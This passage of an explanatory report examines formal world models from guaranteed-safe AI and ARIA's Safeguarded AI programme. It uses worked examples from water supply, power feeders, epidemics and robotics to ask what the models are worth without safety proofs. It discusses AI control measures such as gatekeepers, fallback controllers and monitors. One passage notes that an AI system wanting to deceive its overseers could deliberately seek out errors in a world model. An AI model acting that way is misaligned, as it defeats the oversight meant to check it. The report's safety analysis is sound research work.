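# Formal world models from guaranteed-safe AI as tools for science, engineering and infrastructure planning

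## What a rigorous world model is

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of research proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee about how likely they are to cause harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and described the parts its members share. The world model is a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings change over time, including in response to actions. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of harm. The verifier shows whether an AI system meets the specification, assuming the world behaves as the model describes. How far the proof applies to the real world therefore depends on how good the model is.

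The largest public attempt to build these parts is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. ARIA has backed it with £59m, according to the programme's home page, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, its revised thesis of May 2026. ARIA first planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to vet other AI agents. It wanted the gatekeeper to offer the sort of guarantee that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Candidate fields included power grids, epidemics, clinical trials and supply chains, but ARIA has since shifted the programme towards general tools and cybersecurity.

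Many people doubt that such proofs will ever be achieved for a general-purpose AI system. Dalrymple (2024) acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, that the standard is "commonly considered either impossible or impracticable". If the doubters are right, would the world models still be worth having for an epidemiologist or a grid planner who has no AI system to certify?

The supposition that "proofs never scale" means here that nobody ever manages them for general AI systems acting in open environments, where people, markets and weather all affect the result. Proofs about small systems already work. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, engineers put formally verified software, such as the operating system core seL4, into real machines, including a manned helicopter. The verified parts held up under sustained attack by testers. But Ammann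 notes that the effort of proof has scaled poorly with the size of the system.

### Why a promise about outcomes needs a model

Testing is the obvious alternative to proof. Developers ask an AI system a long list of questions, or have skilled people try to provoke it into behaving badly, and count the failures. This can provide good evidence of a problem, but finding none gives little confidence about the questions nobody thought to ask, which is Dalrymple's main complaint about testing.

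Some guarantees go further than testing but still need no model of the world. An engineer can prove, for instance, that changing a few pixels of a picture never changes the label that a particular neural network gives it. This proof covers only the network's inputs and outputs, while harm comes from the effects of those outputs in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that screens orders for a firm that makes DNA. The system outputs only "accept" or "reject", so one needs a model that relates molecular structure to disease to state the requirement that no accepted sequence could make somebody ill.

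Measuring outcomes in the field can replace a model up to a point. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same conditions. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and then the measured rate no longer applies. A model at least lets the analyst include that change and work out its effect.

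Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Better materials and inspection presumably helped too. Still, the example supports the use of models more than the use of proofs, since engineers achieved most of the improvement with a sound theory and generous safety margins.

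Formally, a world model is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy (the AI system's rule for choosing actions) with a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range. A small example shows why it matters that the world model returns a set of distributions rather than a single one.

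### A water tank

Suppose a town's water tank is 10 metres deep and has a pump that raises the level by 2 metres in every hour that it runs. The state space is the set of conditions the system can be in, which for the tank is every level from 0 to 10 metres. The dynamics are the rule that leads from one state to the next. The next hour's level is this hour's level, plus 2 metres if the pump runs, minus whatever people draw off. A controller, which could be a neural network or a float switch, picks the action. This one runs the pump whenever the level is below 5 metres.

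How much people draw off is uncertain in two ways. Years of records show that households take half a metre in 90% of hours and a full metre in the other 10%. This is Bayesian uncertainty, which a single probability distribution can express. A factory that has just been connected to the main may also take anything up to half a metre an hour, and nobody has grounds for calling one figure more likely than another. This is Knightian uncertainty, where no single distribution is justified, so the modeller writes down a set of possibilities or a set of distributions.

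The chance that the town draws off 1.5 metres in an hour is zero if the factory takes nothing and 10 per cent if it always takes its maximum. A verifier that accounts for not knowing how much the factory takes must use 10 per cent. A modeller who insisted on one number might weight the two cases equally and report 5 per cent, but would have no evidence for that weighting.

The tank has infinitely many possible levels, so a computer cannot try them all. The modeller instead divides the tank into ten bands, each a metre deep. If the level starts between 3 and 4 metres with the pump on, it can end the hour anywhere from 3.5 to 5.5 metres, so the simplified model must allow it to end in any of three bands. A simplified model built this way is a sound over-approximation, which means it includes every behaviour of the detailed model and possibly others. If no path through the bands empties the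 tank or makes it overflow, no path through the detailed model does either.

The drawback is that the band model can raise false alarms. It allows the level to stay between 3 and 4 metres forever, which is impossible in the detailed model because the level rises by at least half a metre in every hour that the pump runs. Proving that a low tank refills would require finer bands.

A certificate is a mathematical object that lets a simple program check that a claim about a model is true. For the tank, the interval from 3.5 to 6.5 metres can serve as a certificate. A level that starts inside it never leaves, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to check this. Below 5 metres, the pump runs and the level rises by 0.5 to 1.5 metres over the hour, so it ends between 4 and 6.5 metres. At 5 metres or above, the pump is off and the level falls by 0.5 to 1.5 metres, so it ends between 3.5 and 6 metres.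 Checking the interval takes much less thought than finding it, and ARIA's programme relies on this difference. Dalrymple wants powerful but untrusted AI systems to search for certificates, and a small program that anyone can inspect to check them. Ammann's standard example is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every path of a system, as a pendulum's energy does under friction, and so proves that the system settles down.

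A compositional model is assembled from parts by stated rules, so that a part can be reused in another model or replaced by a better one. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals to design the modelling language, ARIA asked for several ways of joining parts, which the tank can illustrate. A working pump and a broken pump are two modes of one machine, with a rule for passing between them. Two tanks on the same main run side by side, and their models must use the same value for the flow in the pipe that connects them. A weather model can supply inputs to the tank model, because heat changes how much water households use. If the town buys a pump that adds 3 metres an hour, the engineer replaces that part and leaves the household part unchanged. The certificate also needs only a small change, with its upper end moving from 6.5 to 7.5 metres. ARIA hoped that small changes to large models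 would likewise require only small changes to their proofs.

### One specification, read aloud

Dalrymple offers a specimen of what a specification might look like. With the logical symbols turned into words, it runs:

P( some person is *Harmed* under *AIController* and the same person is not *Harmed* under *DoNothing* ) < 10⁻⁴

This requirement compares two runs of the world model, one with the AI system in control and one with a controller that does nothing. Both runs use the same random draw of how everything unknown might turn out. Over all draws, the probability that anyone comes to harm in the first run but not in the second must be below 1 in 10,000.

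Both runs use the same random draw, so a person whom a storm would have hurt anyway does not count against the AI system. The comparison treats each person separately, so a controller that spares a thousand people but injures one other fails on that draw. The result depends heavily on what "do nothing" means. On a power grid, doing nothing might black out a city. Few people would then escape harm in the do-nothing run, and the specification would barely constrain the controller. Somebody has to choose that baseline, the threshold and the length of time that the runs cover.

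Somebody also has to define "harmed". Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event harms a person if it causes an outcome worse than some default level and a different event would have led to a better one. They say that writing this definition into a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

The formula averages over the unknowns, which suits Bayesian uncertainty. Handling Knightian uncertainty requires finding the worst case, and a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), adds a worst-case search to the operations that the specification language should support.

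### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models from 0 to 5 by how far people can rely on them. The tank illustrations were added for this report.

- Level 0: there is no world model. Assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data and in the way engineers built the system. A network that has simply copied past operators of the pump would sit here.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator stands in for the world. It predicts the next water level from earlier ones, and nobody can say on what grounds.
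- Level 2: a machine-learning system generates probabilistic causal models, which state what causes what and with what probability. People test the system by checking that it gives enough credence to models that humans have already written, such as those in the scientific literature.
- Level 3: human experts have fully audited the probabilistic causal models, whether or not a machine helped to write them. The tank model belongs here once a water engineer has gone through it.
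- Level 4: a formal proof shows that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics. "Plus 2 metres an hour" would have to follow from the mechanics of water and pumps.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, this time because the specification holds in every possible world. One can prove that the pump's control program never divides by zero, whatever its sensors report. One cannot prove in this way that the tank never runs dry, since in some possible world it leaks.

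The scale ranks approaches by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Ranking them by usefulness to a scientist or planner would give a different order. Level 5, the top of the scale, has no model to query, and neither does level 0. If the proofs are never produced, any remaining value must come from the levels between. Dalrymple aimed the programme's machine-learning work at levels 2 to 4.

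The boundaries between levels are somewhat imprecise. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, though level 3 seems to fit the definitions better. Writing a model by hand makes its assumptions easiest to understand and control, but they accept that this may not scale to the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. For such systems, they suggest that language models could write the world models as readable programs, which would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how much auditing follows. They expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty. Level 4 requires enormous computation, and even a perfect theory of physics would still need data. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

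One system can use a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. For people, the proposal is to rely on Knightian uncertainty, which means listing a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and having the verifier check every one. This keeps the model readable but makes it vague, so it is less useful to a planner who wants to know what people will probably do than it is for verification.

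Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model this way by pointing out that a model can include a bound on its own error. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a guarantee proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The model's accuracy therefore limits how much even a correct proof can guarantee. With hourly steps and an error chance of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent after 100 hours and about 37 per cent after 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

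They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must itself be able to predict the world well. This seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside a network that nobody can read. The argument does not show that people can have accurate models in a form that experts can audit. They acknowledge that there may be a basic trade-off between readability and accuracy in models of human behaviour.

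### The other "world models"

Much of the AI industry also uses the term "world model" for a learned simulator, which belongs at level 1. This is a neural network trained on data to predict what a system does next, without stated causes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this literature. It defines such a model as one that condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state, then uses that state and a proposed action to predict the next state, the next observation, a reward and perhaps a safety cost. An AI agent can use the predictions to plan, or train on experience the model generates.

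This is the same job that the tank model does, but learned models work differently inside. The Dreamer systems learn behaviour by simulating trajectories in a compressed internal state, and an engineer may be unable to see which physical facts that state retains. MuZero, a game-playing system, predicts only what helps it to choose good moves. Genie generates interactive video environments, and Wang and colleagues caution that a future which looks plausible need not be causally or physically correct. They distinguish simulators built from physical equations, whose conditions of validity can be stated, from learned ones, which depend on their data and on how well they generalise beyond them. The tank's engineer, for example, can say that the model fails if a pipe bursts. How well either kind predicts must be judged separately, because a readable model can still be inaccurate.

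"Learned" has two opposites, "mechanistic" and "formal", which people often confuse. A mechanistic model is built from stated causes and laws. A formal model is written in a language with exact semantics, so software can check it, combine it with other models and query it. An epidemic simulator in thousands of lines of undocumented code is mechanistic but not formal. Science and engineering have had mechanistic models for centuries, so guaranteed-safe AI would mostly add formality. A digital twin is a model of a particular physical asset or system that its operators keep up to date with data from that asset or system. It can be mechanistic, learned or a mixture.

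### The language that ARIA asked for

Scientists already have many formal ways of writing models, and the groups that use them often do not know one another's. ARIA treated that fragmentation as part of the problem. Its call of April 2024 listed the kinds of model that one new language should hold, if possible all of them:

- differential equations, including those with random terms;
- Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the present one;
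- Petri nets, diagrams of tokens moving between places that suit queues and supply chains;
- hybrid systems, which mix smooth change with sudden switches;
- causal and other probabilistic models, up to and including large language models treated as probabilistic programs.

The language was meant to combine Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty with "partiality", which covers computations that never return an answer. It was meant to express three relations between two models: that they behave identically, that one is a sound over-approximation of the other, or that they differ by no more than a stated amount. It was also meant to check at least two kinds of certificate and to represent a neural network of 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. Dalrymple wanted a general framework in which specialists could list the things that exist in their own fields, much as physicists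 and ecologists both write differential equations. He did not want a fixed list for the whole world because he thought it would be endless.

ARIA offered up to £3.5m for the first year, across 10 to 16 awards. It hoped the language would eventually have a single definition about as long as a dissertation. The most ambitious possibility in the call was one composite model of every process that matters for protecting humanity from catastrophe.

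Two of the design choices affect whether anyone else would want the result. First, ARIA put concise descriptions of a system ahead of fast computation with them. That may suit a prover, but a planner who has to run a model ten thousand times needs speed. Second, Dalrymple sets conditions for a first application. Experts should already broadly agree on how the system works, measurements should be available, small initial errors should not ruin the prediction, and there should be an existing method to compare against. Ideally the only difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts". A power grid fits these conditions well, weather (one of the thesis's own candidates) fits less well, and an unsettled scientific question does not fit.

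ARIA expected uses outside AI safety from the start. The 2024 call named climate modelling, computer-aided engineering, risk assessment for insurers and asset managers, and macroeconomics. It compared the best case to the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd published in 1970 and which underlies the database language SQL. Codd's idea spread because firms with no interest in its mathematics found it made their records easier to query. The call did not estimate how many modellers had a comparable need.

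## What such a model is worth without a safety proof

Without the verifier and the safety specification, a world model still describes a system in a form that people and software can read. Most of what scientists and planners do with such a description involves no proof about an AI system.

Simulation is the simplest example. The water engineer can run the tank model through a dry summer, once with one pump and once with two, and compare the results. Inference works backwards, using a record of water levels to estimate how much the factory has probably been drawing. Dalrymple and colleagues want to infer whole theories as well as single numbers. Given data D, they want the probability P(T | D) of each theory T, where a theory can be a readable program that states what causes what. Computing this exactly is usually impossible, so they propose approximations. One is to train a neural network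 to generate theories roughly in proportion to their probability. Another, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a pool of candidate theories and reweights them as data arrive. Both should become more accurate with more computing.

Scientists would want such tools even if nobody ever verified a controller. Simulation and inference are good reasons to build a mechanistic model, but researchers already do both with ordinary code, so these uses are a rather weak reason to make the model formal.

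### What a formal language adds

Anyone who writes a formal model has to state assumptions that might otherwise stay in an undocumented line of code. Dalrymple and colleagues note that developers in other safety-critical industries must list every premise behind the claim that their system is safe enough, which lets a regulator dispute them one at a time. A town council could dispute the assumptions in a flood plan's formal model in the same way.

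In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this requires a formal world model. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing their worries and arguing over why each one would or would not be a problem. He is probably right for a dozen worries, since prose takes less work. A formal model is more useful when there are thousands of assumptions, because software can search it for ones that conflict.

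Hatfield-Dodds also maintains Hypothesis, a software library that shows how much people can do without proofs. A programmer states a property that should always hold, and Hypothesis generates random inputs to look for a case that breaks it. He estimates that about a million developers use it. The same method works on a world model. An engineer can generate 100,000 random summers and check whether any of them empties the tank. If none does, the tank could still run dry in a summer that wasn't tested. If one does, the engineer knows for certain that the tank can run dry in the model, and can replay that summer to see what went wrong.

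A shared formal language should help most when models are combined. ARIA gave two examples in 2024: a lockdown changes the pattern of demand on the power grid, and a vaccine research programme changes the course of an epidemic. If separate teams write these models in unrelated code, somebody has to translate between them by hand. If the teams use a common formal language, software can check that the models use the same units, time steps and population, but somebody still has to measure whether a lockdown raises household demand by 5 per cent or 15.

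A formal model can also answer narrow questions with a firm bound. Nora Ammann, who later took over as director of ARIA's programme, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that guaranteeing a certain virus cannot infect people does not require simulating a human body. One would model every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, each pair on a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus into the cell, it cannot infect. She accepts that her wider scheme for biological defence, which starts from this calculation, is too hard for now.

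Some small bounds make a proof about the AI system unnecessary. Ammann describes the black-box simplex, in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simple one stands by. Engineers check only that the system stays in states from which the simple controller could still recover. In the town's tank, the level rises by 0.5 to 1.5 metres an hour with the pump on and falls by the same amount with it off. Four lines of arithmetic show that any neural network, whatever its size, can run the pump while the level is between 1.5 and 8.5 metres, because the tank can't empty or overflow within an hour. Outside that range, the float switch takes over and brings the level back.

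It fails if the model is wrong, for instance if a main bursts and the level drops by 3 metres in an hour. This is why Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, wants software that compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions and switches to a backup when they disagree. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Engineers trained it entirely in simulation, where the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to reproduce. They approximated the rubber with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody has proved how large the error is, but a monitor could detect if the real ball began to behave differently from the simulated one.

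Detection is useful to anyone who runs physical equipment, with or without AI. It works better when the model predicts a narrower range. If the tank's level rises by only 0.1 metres in an hour with the pump on, something outside the model must be affecting it, perhaps a leak or a failing pump. But if a pipe leaks 0.3 metres an hour while households draw 0.5 metres and the factory draws nothing, the level rises by 1.2 metres, which is well within the model's range, and the leak goes unnoticed. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much water the factory takes, so a meter on the factory's pipe would improve leak detection more than a better level sensor would.

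### Two feeders

The same problem is worse for rare events. Suppose the town's pumping station has two feeders, the cables that bring in electricity, and either one can run the pump. From records, the engineer will say only that each feeder has a probability between 0.01 and 0.03 of failing on a given day. How likely are both to fail on the same day?

The usual method multiplies the middle values, which gives 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or about one day in seven years. Dalrymple and colleagues use this rule for redundant parts, on the stated condition that the failures are independent. Failures of two cables that share a trench or a substation are not independent. If the engineer knows nothing about how the failures are related, the engineer can safely say only that both feeders fail together no more often than either one fails. In the worst case, each feeder fails with probability 0.03 and they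 always fail together, so the bound is 0.03, or about 11 days a year. This is 75 times the first estimate.

Adding a third feeder of the same kind does not lower this bound, because three feeders that always fail together still fail with probability 0.03. An engineer who multiplied the three failure probabilities would get 0.000008 and believe that the third feeder had made the town's supply fifty times safer. The bound better reflects what the town knows, since the third feeder might run through the same trench as the others. But the bound stays the same however many feeders the town adds, so it cannot help the town decide how many to buy.

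Suppose each day without power costs the town £100,000, and a standby generator would cost £200,000 a year. Because the dependence is unknown, the expected loss could be anywhere between nothing and £1.1m a year, so the town can't tell whether the generator is worth buying.

Now suppose the engineer learns that at most 10 per cent of a feeder's failures come from a cause that disables both feeders. In the worst case, a shared cause occurs with probability 0.003 and each feeder fails on its own with probability 0.027. The chance of losing both is then at most about 0.003 + 0.027², or 0.0037. The expected loss is at most £136,000 a year, so the town's average cost is lower without the generator. A third feeder would lower the bound by only about a fifth, to about 0.0030, because almost all the remaining risk comes from shared causes.

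The bounds also show which data to gather. Better records might lower the upper limit for each feeder from 0.03 to 0.02, which would cut the original bound by a third. Learning that shared causes make up at most 10 per cent of failures would cut it to an eighth. So the engineer should check the cable maps and the outage log before paying for a better estimate of each failure rate. A log of 29 failures on one feeder, none from a shared cause, would be enough to support the 10 per cent limit. If shared causes made up 10 per cent or more of that feeder's failures, the chance of finding none among 29 would be under 5 per cent. At one failure every 50 days, that takes about four years of records, provided the cables and the weather have not changed much in that time.

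### Safe bounds and sharp predictions

Ammann's defence of guaranteed-safe AI depends on preferring safe bounds to exact predictions. She writes that a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without being exact, and that a guarantee needs the model to be right. That is a good answer for a verifier, but a planner usually needs exactness too, since two options that both keep the temperature below 50 degrees may differ greatly in cost. Her virus test has the same drawback, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies, which work by getting into human cells. A safety board might accept that loss, but a drug company looking for therapies could not use the test as a filter.

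Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment under Ammann's post, calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be both feasible and informative. This seems too strong for engineered systems, where the 10 per cent cap on shared causes produced a bound that settled a real choice. The objection is more plausible for open systems. In an epidemic, a bound that covers everything a million people might do may be little narrower than the full range from no one falling ill to everyone falling ill.

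In the language that ARIA asked for, an engineer could store in one model both a best guess of the dependence between the feeders and the full range of possible dependence. A planner who queried the best guess would get about 0.0004, while a safety inspector who queried the range would get 0.03. The gap shows how much the plan depends on the feeders being independent, which is worth knowing before signing a contract. But somebody has to supply and defend the best guess. Modellers on a project that aims only at guarantees have little reason to do that work, so a planner who inherits their model may find only the ranges.

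### Three ways for the proofs to fail

How much would be left if the proofs never arrived depends on why they never arrived. Dalrymple set out an early version of his plan on an internet forum in late 2022, under the name he uses online. There davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, made the plan depend on several hypotheses, three of which matter here:

- Scientific Sufficiency: people can build a world model that covers enough of the important dynamics and that humans understand as well as they understand existing science.
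- Deontic Sufficiency: people can write down a readable set of conditions on the future that would make humanity's survival very likely.
- Model-Checking Feasibility: software can prove, soon enough to be useful, that an AI system meets those conditions in that model.

He thought that if any of these were false, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". The three flops would be very different for a scientist or planner.

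If only the model-checking hypothesis fails, the models are as good as ever, because the difficulty of finding a proof doesn't affect how well a model predicts. There are reasons to expect this failure. Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than verification tools can handle. Some tools also treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, so their conclusions may not apply to the actual network. Ammann largely agrees about big networks. She replies that the guarantees concern the world model, which may contain small neural networks but nothing on that scale.

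A model can also provide evidence of safety that falls short of proof. Ammann distinguishes a proof that two subsystems never run at the same time, a proof that some failure has a probability of at most 1 per cent, and a calculation that would reach the right probability if it ran for long enough. The last is weaker because it may not yet have found a rare way of failing, but more computing makes it more trustworthy. Most planners would have asked for an estimate of this kind rather than a proof. In 2024 ARIA widened its programme to accept such estimates, provided they included adversarial training.

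### Could anyone build a good enough model?

A failure of Scientific Sufficiency is more serious, because a model too poor for a proof may be too poor for anything else. Most of the criticism has been about Scientific Sufficiency. The plan called for a model on many levels, from quantum chemistry up to everyday objects. Critics replied that researchers cannot even reliably predict from quantum simulations whether a material will be a superconductor. Supporters hoped to build the model for less than the cost of the Large Hadron Collider, but the critics doubted that anyone could. They also asked how one would prove that an AI-run robot factory was safe, since a system that could not run a factory would be of little use. They wanted small prototypes early on, because they expected these to fail and thought it better to find that out on a small scale.

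Andrew Dickson, whose essay Ammann quotes and answers, adds that a proof applies only to a simplified model of the world, and that even a perfect model would need detailed data about the starting conditions. His example is the Perseverance rover. Engineers formally checked the computer that helped it land on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have ended the mission.

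Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and that in a world model these beliefs are at least written down. On starting conditions, Ammann replies that modellers do not need to know the exact state if the model tracks a range of possible states. She also expects AI systems to write much of the model and human experts to review it.

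These replies are a better defense of the attempt to build such models than of any particular model. But Dickson's objection is milder for a planner than it looks, because he is disputing the word "guarantee". In a passage that Ammann quotes, he says that the claims would be "much more reasonable" if people wanted formal models only for rough estimates of failure rates.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that parts of reality are unknown, a problem planners cannot escape so easily. He says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists do not know what much of our genetic material does. No modelling language can supply the missing facts. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal Hatfield-Dodds was attacking, answered under Ammann's post that nobody had meant to predict safety this way. He said a board of experts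 would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesis machine would make only those.

That may well be good security, but it works by avoiding any model of biology, so it gives biologists nothing to use. The same is true of several partial successes that Dalrymple and colleagues expect even if their larger ambitions fail, such as remote kill switches and hardware that works only in permitted places. Guaranteed-safe AI could do quite well in these ways and still produce very few world models.

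Whether a model is good enough also depends on who searches it and how many plans they compare. Suppose a planner scores 100 equally good plans, and the errors in their scores are independent and typically about £1m. The highest-scoring plan will look about £2.5m better than it is, because it is the one whose score is the biggest overestimate. A powerful AI system that searched a billion plans would find one that looked about £6m better than it was. An AI system that wanted to deceive its overseers could look for such errors on purpose. A model that is adequate for comparing a few reservoirs can therefore be quite inadequate for containing a hostile superintelligence. One commenter on davidad's post made a similar point, that a formal statement of a task might have some use even if it could not withstand superintelligent adversaries.

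The length of the forecast matters in the same way. With an error chance ε of 0.001 at each step, the lower bound (1 − ε)ⁿ falls to 0.37 after 1,000 steps. Raising it to 0.99 would require cutting ε a hundredfold, to about 0.00001. A grid operator who measures the real state every hour and restarts the forecast from it needs the model to be accurate for only a few steps at a time. Somebody deciding where to put a dam for the next sixty years can't correct the forecast this way, so their position is closer to the verifier's. Under the formula, any error also voids the guarantee, whereas a planner can often tolerate small ones.

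Critics also argue that building a readable model that predicts the world as well as the best AI systems would be about as hard as making those systems understandable. If the model predicted less well, people would use the AI systems instead. This is a strong argument against a single readable model of everything, and it has grown stronger as AI systems have improved. It is weaker against narrow, detailed models. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Similarly, an engineer can write down how a water network behaves without knowing the best way to run it, then use those rules to check any strategy an AI system proposes.

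The claim that "the world cannot be modelled well enough" covers at least two situations. A model may be good enough for ordinary use but unable to withstand a superhuman adversary, in which case a planner loses little by not having the proof. But if the mechanism is unknown or chaotic, or depends on what particular people decide, the model can support neither a safety proof nor ordinary planning.

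### When nobody can define harm

The remaining possibility is that the models are good and the proofs are feasible, but nobody can say what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. By Goodhart's law, a simpler measure may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a powerful system optimises for the measure.

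Formal world models would keep most of their scientific use without a safety proof. An epidemiologist, for example, could still use one to answer questions about infections and hospital beds, which people can count without agreeing on a definition of harm.

Planning suffers more, because choosing between plans requires a standard for which is better. Ministers can look at a table of expected deaths and costs for five options and choose for themselves, which is roughly what happens now, but they cannot do that for a million options. If software chooses, Goodhart's law applies to flood defences and hospitals much as it does to AI safety. For example, a search for the plan with the fewest hospital admissions might select one that closes hospitals, which would reduce admissions without making people healthier.

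The value of the models without a safety proof depends on why the proof is missing. Proof search may be too hard, the models may be bad, or harm may be impossible to define, and the models remain useful in the first and third cases. AI systems have made formal proof much easier, so if proofs about general AI still fail to arrive, the trouble probably lies with the models or the specifications. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer who was sure of failure gave a 50 per cent chance that proof search would be to blame and split the rest equally between the other two explanations. Good models would then survive in 75 per cent of cases. If easier proof makes the first explanation one-fifth as likely relative to the other two, the figure drops to 58 per cent. It should perhaps drop by less, since bounding what a neural network does to a power grid is a different job from proving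 a theorem in mathematics and may stay hard.

### Known science and open questions

Even good models may be more useful to engineers than to scientists. Dalrymple's 2024 conditions for a first application amounted to asking for systems that are known and predictable in principle. Ammann similarly recommends the approach for fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She thinks there are more such fields than people suppose.

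These are sensible conditions for a proof, but they exclude much of the research frontier, where scientists do not yet agree on the mechanism. In a discussion under his original proposal, Dalrymple wrote that the modelling stage would be "mostly consolidating science that's already understood". He expected the large effects on the world to come from engineering, with AI systems searching for designs inside a model of known science. A formal library of known science would fall short of a tool for discovery, but it would still help researchers, much as a good textbook does, and it might expose gaps between fields.

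ARIA's revised thesis of May 2026 moves closer to what scientists do. It adds scientific modelling as an application, in fields such as ecology, epidemiology and macroeconomics, and drops certified autonomy as the goal for that work. In these fields the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain, so ARIA suggests moving the target of verification "from correctness to consistency". Verification would then check whether a set of claims can all be true together, rather than whether each claim is true of the system.

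Consistency is a much weaker property, but a scientist can still learn something by checking it. Suppose one study of a new disease finds that patients are infectious for 4 to 6 days. Another finds that they meet 8 to 12 people a day, and a third that each meeting passes on the infection with a probability of 3 to 5 per cent. Multiplying these gives between about 1 and 3.6 new infections per patient. If case counts show that each patient infects 3 others, the four findings are consistent, but only just. Even with the most contacts and the highest chance of infection, patients would have to be infectious for at least 5 days to infect 3 others. The check therefore narrows the first study's range from 4 to 6 days to 5 to 6, without any new measurement. If the case counts had shown 5 infections per patient, software could have detected the contradiction but not identified which study was wrong.

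This approach does not require an agreed theory of the disease, so it suits unsettled science better than the 2024 conditions did. It does require published ranges that reflect the real uncertainty. Researchers often report ranges that are too narrow, and a checker that takes them at face value will find false contradictions or narrow a range until it excludes the true value.

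## What the Safeguarded AI programme has built and tested

ARIA-funded researchers developing mathematics and software have published their methods, so outsiders can examine them. The industrial pilots are harder to judge, partly because ARIA lets each pilot team keep its models proprietary. The best-documented software is ULTIMATE, a University of York program that calculates probabilities across several linked models. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists it among the active awards.

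### Several models, one answer

ULTIMATE extends an established method called probabilistic model checking. An engineer describes a system as a set of states, with probabilities of moving between them, and asks a question in a formal language, such as how likely a robot is to finish a task within 90 seconds. A program called a model checker computes the answer from the model, without running random trials. The standard checkers, PRISM and Storm, analyse one model at a time, but many systems need several models of different types. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows how to join these models.

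Their main example is a robot arm that helps a person with restricted mobility to put on a coat. It has four models:

- Picking up the coat. This model runs in continuous time, because the question is about seconds.
- Monitoring the person. A fast neural network and a slower, more accurate one judge whether the person is all right.
- Controlling the monitor. The controller sets how often the monitor uses each network.
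- Dressing. The robot chooses between dressing the person slowly and quickly, and knows the person's state only through the monitor.

Some numbers in these models are computed from another model. For instance, the dressing model uses the probability that the arm picks up the coat within 90 seconds, which ULTIMATE computes by running a checker on the picking model. Other numbers come from logs, measurements or an expert. In the paper's example, ULTIMATE uses a list of recorded times to estimate the rate at which the arm attempts to pick up the coat.

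If these are seconds, the three times average 67 seconds, which is a rate of 0.015 attempts a second. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and that the arm tries again after half of its failures. An attempt then settles the matter, by success or by giving up, with probability 0.9. The probability of success within 90 seconds is

(0.8 / 0.9) × (1 − e^(−0.015 × 0.9 × 90)) ≈ 0.63

ULTIMATE would put 0.63 into the dressing model and continue the analysis. The figure is low partly because this type of model assumes that an attempt is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has lasted. Under that assumption, even the first attempt has a 26 per cent chance of overrunning the 90 seconds. The assumption is explicit, so an engineer who thinks it unrealistic can change it.

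Where data are scarce, ULTIMATE can combine them with an expert's estimate. If an engineer's guess of 0.9 counts for as much as 10 attempts, and the arm then succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, the combined estimate is (9 + 14) / 30, or 0.77. ULTIMATE passes only this estimate to the next model, not the number of attempts behind it. ARIA had asked for a language that could also carry sets of distributions. ULTIMATE's links cannot do this, although a user can vary a number and rerun the calculation.

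### Models that depend on each other

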